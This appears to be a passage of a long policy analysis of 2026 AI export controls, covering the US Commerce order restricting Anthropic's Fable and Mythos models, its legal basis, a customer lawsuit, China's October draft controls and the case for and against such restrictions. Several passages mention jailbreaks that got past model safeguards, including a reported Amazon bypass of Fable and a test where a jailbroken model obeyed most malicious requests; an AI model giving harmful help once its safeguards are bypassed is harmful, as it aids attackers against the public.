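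Another possible explanation for the order is unrelated to the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer noted at the time that a related report, which said a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, rested on a single source, and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue. A worry about links to China would fit the order's legal basis much better than a bypass of Fable's safeguards does, and it may be what Commerce meant by diversion risks. But it would not explain why a new filter on Fable was enough to end the restriction.

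Other developers also came under pressure, though they received no such letter. On the day Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that BIS sends to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually restrict dealings with particular foreign parties and often precede a public rule. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chip-making equipment for China. Lutnick's letter was unusual because it covered every foreign person in the world.

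The first power Lutnick cited appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when it judges the risk too great that the item will be used for, or diverted to, a "military-intelligence end use". The countries of concern are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and other countries under embargo or listed as supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule applies to their military intelligence services wherever they operate.

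"Military-intelligence end use" is also limited to developing, making, operating or maintaining certain military items, or building something into them, in support of such a service. If a Russian military spy used Fable to break into a bank, that might not qualify unless the hacking software itself counted as a military item. Lutnick did not identify any such use or any service that had tried to obtain the models.

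The government's best defence of the order's worldwide scope is the risk of diversion through countries that are not listed. Someone in Moscow can use an account in Dubai, and Anthropic's investigations show that users in Iran and Russia reached Claude although the company does not offer it there. A ban limited to the listed countries would have added little to Anthropic's existing policy. But almost anything sold abroad could be diverted, so if a general possibility of diversion is enough to justify a restriction, the list of countries places no limit on the power. The section also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial, which makes very little sense for an applicant such as a hospital in Toronto, though it does for Russian military intelligence.

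The second power comes from the Export Control Reform Act, in *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, 50 USC 4817. This section covers technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" and does not depend on a military-intelligence user, so it suits a general worry about hacking far better. Subsection (b)(1) allows interim controls, but the act requires the government to identify such technologies through a process involving several departments and a notice and comment period. The process must consider what other countries are developing and whether a control would work. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process before restricting Fable and Mythos.

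Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. He said that an is-informed letter does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that no interagency review had taken place. That reasonably describes the first power, which is quick but covers only certain military users. It does not show that Commerce met the conditions of the second, which reaches further but requires a slower process. To defend the whole order, the government would have needed a power that was both quick and broad.

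Kessler neither confirmed nor denied the reported call from Jassy. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)).

### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

Even a valid power to control the models would cover only their export. The weights are the easiest case because they are information that lets whoever holds them run the model, which fits the definition of technology reasonably well. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the cleanest fit for export law. Since Anthropic had not published the weights, they remained subject to the EAR.

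The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption for widely available software. That looks doubtful, because Anthropic had made a service widely available but had not released the software. The same fact helps Anthropic argue that a foreign customer who asks Fable for help with a contract does not receive an export.

A release has to reveal technology or source code to a foreign person, and the customer sees only an answer, not the weights, the architecture or the source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* also requires an exporter to get permission before using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to cause a release. That would cover a password that opens the file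 of weights, but not a Claude password, which only lets the customer converse with the model.

Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, argued that Lutnick's letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. BIS's long-standing view that cloud computing is a service, not an export, also suggests this. If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept Fable online and withheld only the weights from foreigners. Few companies would have tested this reading when the letter threatened prosecution.

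The Harvard essay also compares model access with object code. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because an American company that sends object code abroad does export software. But a customer of Fable in Toronto does not receive even object code.

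Commerce will probably reply that access may eventually give a foreign company, through distillation, much of what the weights would have. Anthropic has weakened its own position by complaining, with large numbers, that Chinese companies do this. The essay argues that object code does not count as a release just because a program could be extracted from it, and that distillation should be treated the same way. This is a persuasive reading of the present rules, but distillation can still do harm. A narrower order could have required licences for customers who collect answers in bulk, or for known competitors in China, without restricting a Canadian programmer who asks Fable to fix ten lines of code.

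Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, that an answer explaining how to build or use controlled hacking software might itself meet the EAR's definition of technology. This avoids the difficulty about what a customer sees, because Anthropic plainly releases each answer to the user. In the Law Reform Institute's test, public models produced information that arms regulations probably control, which shows that the theory can apply to real answers.

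However, it fits this order badly. Lutnick required licences for the models and did not mention any type of answer. Most Fable users ask for nothing related to hacking, and an answer the model has not yet generated is at most potential access. Rozenshtein recognises that a complete ban would need a preventive justification: that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the controlled answers from foreigners. The legal argument would then depend on how serious Amazon's bypass was, and it would also apply to GPT-5.5 and any other model that gives the same answers.

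Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay examined the letter's text and found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The later judgement is more reliable because the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence and did not explain the connection with Fable. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which also suggests that existing export controls do not cover remote use.

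The Treasury's sanctions powers apply more clearly to some online services, and its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services. But the law that grants these powers forbids restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells software for managing lawsuits, sued the government in Washington over the order (Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States). Legion had a contract to use Fable and was building it into its products, partly with programmers who worked remotely from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

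Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)) and that access to a model in the cloud is not a release. It also claimed that no classification on the control list covers such access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That claim is correct but would not have won the case alone, because section 744.22 can apply to items that are not on any list. The argument about release was stronger. If Legion's Canadian programmers received no technology, Commerce had nothing to license, whatever it thought of the risk. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, but that argument applies mainly under sanctions law, which Lutnick had not cited.

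No court ruled on the order. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, a lawyer at Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, complained that a federal agency could still shut off a commercial AI service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's designation within days of receiving it, but chose to negotiate over the June order.

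The order remains untested as a precedent. Kessler told the House hearing that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also said developers who ignored the voluntary scheme now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

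## China's October 2026 proposal to restrict AI exports

Four months after the American order against Anthropic, China proposed its own export controls on AI. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published them on 16 October 2026 in Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The announcement includes a draft list of technologies that companies could no longer export freely. It also requires companies to register exports of those technologies, and this requirement took effect the same day.

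### A draft list and a rule already in force

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks), computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. Companies could not export the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones. The public could comment until 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not published a final version, so the bans and licence requirements had not yet taken effect.

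The catalogue covers technology but not goods made with it. A finished Chinese drone with a targeting computer therefore falls under China's separate laws on arms and dual-use items. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, often in areas where Chinese companies are strong. In 2020 they added recommendation algorithms while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. In July 2025 they added battery manufacturing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field.

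Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register in the commerce ministry's online system before it exports any technology on the draft list, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list, and must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The announcement does not mention approval, so on paper a company can go ahead once it has registered, although the ministry learns of each deal while it can still object.

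### What China would ban

The proposed bans depend mainly on a model's training data and an agent's purpose. Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on China's "core data". This is the most sensitive class of data under the Data Security Law of 2021, and it bears on national security, the foundations of the economy or major public interests. The ban would almost certainly cover a model trained on military intercepts. Officials would find compliance hard to check because nobody can reliably determine a model's training data from its weights, so they would have to rely on the developer's records.

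The draft would also ban the export of agents built specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. This ban would cover only agents that reach the performance thresholds in the entry for restricted agents, according to Rong Zhihui's article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). It would therefore not cover a military agent that falls below those thresholds.

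A third ban covers AI that generates malicious code and alters it, presumably to evade detection. Exporting AI that helps people find security flaws would require only a licence. The distinction is sensible, since defenders need to find flaws and have little use for malware, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose models. In Amazon's tests, for example, Claude Fable 5 both found flaws and showed how to exploit one.

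### What would need a licence

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in the American AI Diffusion Rule
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose are the same as weights
- its abilities are at the world's leading level, which the draft defines as a place in the top ten.

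Training on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would also bring a model into the restricted category.

The tests overlap, but each covers models that the others miss. If a developer makes a model with fewer than 2 trillion weights but trains it for longer, the first test may cover it. A strong model trained with little compute may fall below both numerical thresholds and still rank in the top ten. The capability test therefore addresses the common complaint that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. However, published accounts of the draft do not specify the benchmark or who will do the ranking. The test's reach also depends on whether each company counts once, because the leading laboratories sell several versions of their models and could fill ten places between them. An unchanged model could need a licence in March but not in June because foreign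 competitors had overtaken it.

The thresholds for agents are more detailed. An agent would need a licence if it met any one of these descriptions, according to Rong:

| Ability | Size | Required performance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Divides a task into 20 or more steps | 80 percent accuracy in dividing it, 90 percent success on each step |
| Teamwork | 60 or more agents at once | No more than twice a single agent's time, 85 percent consistency |
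| Using tools | 200 or more outside tools | 90 percent accuracy in choosing, 90 percent success when combining three or more |

The planning test is fairly easy to meet. If an agent succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, it will complete all 20 steps only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). Many commercial agents probably do better. Rong expects the thresholds to affect office products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if those companies transfer the technology abroad or install it there.

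A separate set of three conditions describes something closer to battle management. To meet all three, an agent must plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least ten agents, control ten or more units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 percent of human players in standard strategy games. Programs by Tencent and NetEase already beat nearly all humans at such games. The companies could keep selling the games abroad but might need a licence to export the decision-making software behind them.

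The restricted list also includes designs for some advanced chips and methods for linking and managing clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. A Chinese company that wanted to sell a Gulf state the complete plan for such a cluster would have to apply for a licence.

### Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. AKE's *China* (2026), a note by a risk consultancy, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks. K3 exceeds the size threshold by 40 percent and in July would also have met the capability test. Stronger American models have appeared since, but even if K3 fell out of the top ten, the proposal would still cover it because of its size.

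The size test covers K3 regardless of its training compute, which depends on how many of its weights it uses for each token. If K3 used all of them, its training would reach 10²⁶ operations under the Diffusion Rule's formula after about 6 trillion tokens, which is little data for a model of this size. If it used only 100 billion, reaching that total would take about 167 trillion tokens, probably far more than Moonshot had.

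Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max also has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The draft names no models, but that size is enough to put Qwen 3.8-Max in the restricted category, regardless of its ranking or training.

For both, however, meeting the tests makes little practical difference, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. Moonshot published K3's weights, and Rong treats the open version of Qwen 3.8-Max as exempt too. Anything the companies have kept private, such as their training methods or an improved version, could still need a licence. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit, but it ranks in the top ten and avoids control only because DeepSeek published it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, by contrast, exceeds 2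 trillion parameters and has closed weights, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

The exclusion covers models that are already public but leaves open how a model's first release would be treated. The commerce ministry addressed this in answers to reporters, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn printed in full in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The ministry lists open-sourcing among the kinds of technology export that would get automatic licences or similar help, so a company could proceed almost as soon as it had filed. The first publication of a restricted model would therefore be an export, but once the weights were public, anyone could pass them on freely.

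Under the EAR, a developer can ordinarily publish weights without telling anyone first, but a Chinese developer would have to tell the government before release. An automatic licence burdens the developer very little, but it gives officials a procedure they could later make stricter without a new law, for instance by reviewing each application. Automatic licensing makes sense only for restricted technology, so a company presumably could not publish a model trained on core data.

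The registration rule already seems to work this way. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The rule was six days old, so registration cannot have taken long. But two well-known companies are a small sample, and the state had a strong reason to publicise an easy case while foreign customers were worried.

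The likely effect on open-weight releases is therefore small at first. Beijing also has reasons not to stop them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concludes that China distributes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent on its technology. The committee wants an American alternative, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but its point about China's interest is plausible. If China closed its models, foreign developers would have to use others, and China would lose whatever influence the models bring.

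Companies abroad can no longer assume that the next release will be open. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported in July that officials had been privately discussing restrictions since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. For open models, the October draft is near the lenient end of that range. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. It could cut off only future models, since people abroad can already download K3.

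### Beijing's reasons and other explanations

The ministry says that non-state groups or other malicious users could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that restrictions will help keep AI under human control. It describes the revision as routine, in line with what other major economies do, and not aimed at any country. It also promises easier exports for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they share technology or train specialists.

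China had emphasised both openness and control before the October proposal. Two months earlier, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted that President Xi Jinping had called in a July speech for open source and sharing, and for AI to remain secure and controllable. The proposal would grant automatic licences for open releases in an attempt to achieve both aims.

The security argument explains the ban on malware technology well, but much less of the rest of the draft. The ministry says solar technology has uses in space and defence, but the draft includes a process for making polysilicon on production lines of at least 30,000 tonnes a year, a scale that matters mostly to industry. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. That could be a security rule, since withholding widely available technology achieves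 little, but it also protects a commercial lead. Analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave both national security and preventing the outflow of core technology as reasons.

The proposal's text fits the case of Manus especially closely. Manus developed a popular AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. Rong thinks the affair did much to shape the new controls. The registration rule supports this view, because it applies when a foreign entity takes control of the owner of Chinese technology, even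 if no files cross a border. If the rule had existed in 2025, officials would have heard about the sale before it was complete and would not have needed to unwind it.

Other explanations concern relations with the United States. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to the two countries' competition. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. Rong sees a list of this kind as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI. The timing is consistent with that view, since Chan reports that the two governments were making progress on a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents. A draft is useful in negotiations because a government can soften it without appearing to retreat. But none of these analysts had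 inside knowledge of the decision, and the talks with Chinese companies had begun months before.

### How the draft compares with American practice

| | US Diffusion Rule, 2025 | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Public regulation | Confidential letter to one company | Public catalogue |
| Notice | Four months before companies had to comply | None | 30 days for comment, but registration at once |
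| Closed weights | Licence above 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions | Licence for two models | Licence if any test is met |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not relevant, as both models were closed | Exempt after a first filing |
| Remote access | Barely restricted | Restricted, as Anthropic read the letter | Outside the controls |

China gave companies much more notice of its licence rules than Anthropic received, and numerical thresholds let developers largely determine in advance how the rules apply to them. The registration rule, however, took effect immediately, even for deals in progress. The ministry's power to extend that rule by notice is somewhat like the American is-informed letter, but as written, it can only require a company to register.

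The draft is also stricter than the Diffusion Rule in that its tests, as Rong describes them, do not exempt closed models that are no more advanced than the best published model. Baidu would need permission to install ERNIE 5.0 for a customer in Jakarta even if the customer could download the stronger Kimi K3.

Neither the three tests for models nor the ministry's answers single out foreign armies. A licensing officer could refuse a sale to a foreign army, but a closed model below all the thresholds would need no licence under this catalogue, regardless of the buyer. The ministry also excludes from the restrictions use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and small versions that run on a customer's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, which would be automatic in lower-risk cases such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud. If the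 United States had applied the same rules in June, Anthropic would have needed permission to send Fable's weights to Toronto, but a programmer there could have kept using the model.

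## The arguments for and against restricting exports

Governments that restrict AI exports assume they can make themselves safer by deciding which foreigners may use a model. How far that is true depends on how much the model would strengthen a foreign army, whether the army could get a similar one elsewhere, and what the country imposing the restriction loses by it.

### The case for restrictions

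A month before the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, the company's policy paper *2028* (2026) argued that a government can field a model's new abilities in targeting, hacking or coordinating drone swarms within weeks. If a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares an army whose AI is three years behind its opponent's to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Both documents call for tighter controls on chips, and *2028* also calls for keeping Chinese companies away from American models. Neither proposes requiring licences for sales to allies.

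Anthropic sees distillation as a way to take this advantage without paying for it. It thinks the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in its chip controls. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Stout (2026) recounts both statements in *Open Models, Closed Minds* and opposes the restrictions that might follow.

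In June, the administration argued that if a foreign user can trick a model into helping with an attack, the government cannot rely on the model's safeguards and has to control who can reach it. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's legal case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model has the mix of civil and military uses they are meant to cover. Hoefer adds that a government worried about irreversible harm may reasonably act before it has proof. Anthropic concedes part of the administration's premise. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic suspects that no model can yet resist every attempt.

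Another argument comes from arms control and concerns responsibility more than safety. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which the United States has not ratified, requires a government to refuse an arms export if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use the arms for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The treaty does not cover AI models, but the same reasoning could apply to a translation service that helps an army choose targets. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups reasoned similarly when they asked Microsoft to suspend business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military, though they addressed the company rather than a licensing office.

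### How much advantage a model gives

The cases are evidence of a smaller military advantage than Amodei's comparison suggests. In the war against Iran, Claude was one part of Maven, which also needed sensors, databases and years of engineering, and the rapid bombing did not produce the political result Washington wanted. For the users in Iran, Russia, Yemen and China whom Anthropic caught, Claude mostly saved labour. It probably helped them most with engineering, such as rocket guidance and radar jamming, where skilled people are scarce.

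Amodei could fairly reply that he is describing future models, not the older ones in these cases. But his comparison assumes a three-year gap, while recent estimates of the American lead over China range from weeks to about eight months.

The claim that an army can field a new ability within weeks holds only if the army already has a platform to run it on. The Pentagon can change the model inside Maven fairly quickly, but NATO, which started without the platform, took 15 months from buying Maven to full accreditation for classified networks.

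The case for restriction is strongest for hacking, because an attacker needs no missiles or sensors. A short lead is also most useful there, since defenders can use the time to repair their systems. According to Anthropic, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a single month with Mythos Preview than in the whole of 2025. A hostile group that gets an equally good model six months later will find fewer flaws. But defenders abroad need the model too if they are to use the delay, because a Canadian hospital may run the same software as an American one. For its first two weeks, the June order kept Mythos from defenders everywhere.

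### Whether other models fill the gap

Withholding an American model achieves little if a rival can download one that is nearly as good. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

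When Kimi K3 appeared in July, observers disagreed about whether it had caught up with American models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind and probably six, partly because he thought it did better on benchmarks than in practice. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test of its hacking abilities by the British and American institutes, found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

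These results are compatible if K3 came close to the frontier in general work but was further behind in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The hacking comparison matters more for export control. American companies have released stronger models since July, so K3 itself is now further behind.

Customers have adopted Chinese models faster than these gaps might suggest. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. These figures are a poor measure of the whole market because they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because counting tokens gives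 extra weight to cheap models that people use for bulk work. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, says businesses still use their open models less than closed ones. Neither source covers armies that run a model on their own networks.

A foreign army can already use open-weight models for translation, summaries and ordinary programming. A closed American model may put it about half a year ahead of what open-weight models allow on the hardest tasks. Withholding that model can be worthwhile if the task is hacking, but it makes little difference to staff work.

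Opponents also argue that restricting exports speeds up the competition. Graylin and Rosenwasser think American chip controls may have had this effect by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper models, which they then gave away. Anthropic replies that executives at those companies name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint, and it cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Research on an earlier control, the American "China Rule" of 2007, suggests that both sides may be right, because a control can delay competitors while encouraging the work that eventually makes it ineffective. Stout reports that Chinese imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but that the affected firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents.

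The release of GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence of a backlash than it appears. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model the day after the June order and promised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. The order may explain the advertising, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before Lutnick wrote his letter.

### Distillation and false accounts

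Export law is poorly suited to preventing distillation. Companies that distil Claude already break Anthropic's terms, and many hide who they are. Stout cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies obtained more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If those exchanges needed a licence, Anthropic, as the exporter, could be penalised for not having one, even though it was deceived.

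The government could instead put Moonshot on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom Americans may not send certain items without a licence. That would punish the right company, but it would not stop anyone from downloading K3. It might not stop Moonshot from getting chips either, since Kratsios said the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

It is also uncertain how much Moonshot gained. Because of the June order, Fable had been publicly available for fewer than 20 days when Moonshot released K3. Fable's answers could have improved the last stage of K3's training but hardly the bulk of it. Mowshowitz similarly called K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought the later part of its training was closer to the American frontier than the earlier part.

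Stout would leave enforcement mainly to the company that runs the service, because it sees payments, disguised connections and patterns of questions long before a regulator does. Anthropic's record partly supports him. The company itself found the users in Iran, Russia and China, but some had already obtained what they wanted.

The law could still help. Anthropic asks Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for companies to share information about them. A government could also require identity checks for customers who buy very large numbers of answers. This would make distillation somewhat harder without affecting most hospitals and programmers, but a company could avoid the checks by spreading its purchases over thousands of small accounts.

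### Whether nationality is a good test of danger

A ban on foreign users leaves much of the danger from jailbreaks in place, because an American criminal can bypass a model's safeguards in the same way. The administration could answer that the police can arrest an American but not a Russian intelligence officer abroad. This is a good reason to keep hostile intelligence services away from the model, but a weak one for excluding a Japanese bank. The ban may not stop those services either, since an intelligence officer can open an account under an American name.

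Open-weight models further limit what the restriction achieves, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, which may already be weak. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Restricting Fable therefore protected only against the misuse of capabilities that an unguarded Chinese model lacked. Fable's advantage in hacking was probably large, but an attacker would have needed a more complete bypass than the one Amazon demonstrated to exploit it.

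### Responsibility for what a buyer does

Under the argument from responsibility, a supplier may have a duty not to help with mass surveillance even if the customer can switch to another supplier. Unit 8200, for example, reportedly planned to move its recordings to another company's cloud after the reports about its use of Microsoft's. But the duty applies only to particular buyers and uses. It can justify cutting off one intelligence unit, and perhaps a whole army with a record of abuse, but not a country's hospitals.

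Governments may not apply the principle consistently to close partners, and export law does not cover what a government does with its own country's models. The deadliest incident with a documented link to AI targeting software was the strike on the school in Minab, in which the missiles, the software and the army were all American.

### How allied governments reacted to the June order

The order treated America's closest partners the same as its rivals. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) noted that it applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Anthropic had given Canada access to Mythos earlier the same month, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. Two days after the order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called the situation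 a consequence of relying too much on certain models. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

*Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) collects responses from European politicians. The only serving minister among them, France's Benjamin Haddad, wrote that Europe "cannot settle for being an open market" for technology that others control. Several of the rest had political reasons to sound alarmed. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, described the order as a wake-up call and named four French companies that he thought could compete with American ones. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model, but if he meant Fable, the pilots were at most a few days old.

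The European Commission asked that any solution not be "discriminatory against partners", according to an article in the Grenada Chronicle. The article also reports that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details. A White House spokesman told Axios that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected both the United States and its allies. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the idea that Washington was targeting Europe. It says that officials used export law because it was the only tool immediately available, and that Americans lost access to the models too.

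It is harder to tell whether the anger changed what allies buy. The European Union had announced its programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology before the order. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts about 135 government-funded national AI projects in 46 countries, but many of these probably began before the order too. Poland still signed its contract for Palantir's Maven five months after the order. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

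Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, compares the damage to allies' trust now with the damage then. Washington published more about its surveillance and added safeguards, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. European customers still kept using American cloud companies on a large scale. If the comparison holds, allies will keep buying American AI but will demand more control over it and spend more on alternatives.

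### Revenue and foreign staff

The June order probably cost Anthropic little revenue directly, because its older models stayed online. A lasting ban on foreign customers would cost far more, and Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that global sales help American companies pay for their next models. But Anthropic already refuses to serve China, Russia and Iran, so a rule limited to those countries would cost it almost no revenue. The financial objection therefore applies mainly to restrictions on allies and neutral countries.

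Foreign staff are a more immediate concern, since the order covered Anthropic's own employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China, which found that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreigners would exclude most of the engineers. This overstates the effect, because export law does not treat U.S. citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born.

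Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights alone would make it very difficult to recruit foreign researchers in the long term. A government can largely avoid this by exempting employees, as the 2025 Diffusion Rule did for many of them. Lutnick's second letter in June also restored access to Mythos for Anthropic's foreign staff.

### Export controls as leverage over companies

Export controls also give a government power over the company that makes a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum against Anthropic, defended using that power in an October 2026 interview carried by The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael agreed the controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He cited past limits on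 exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of a technology. He also said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model.

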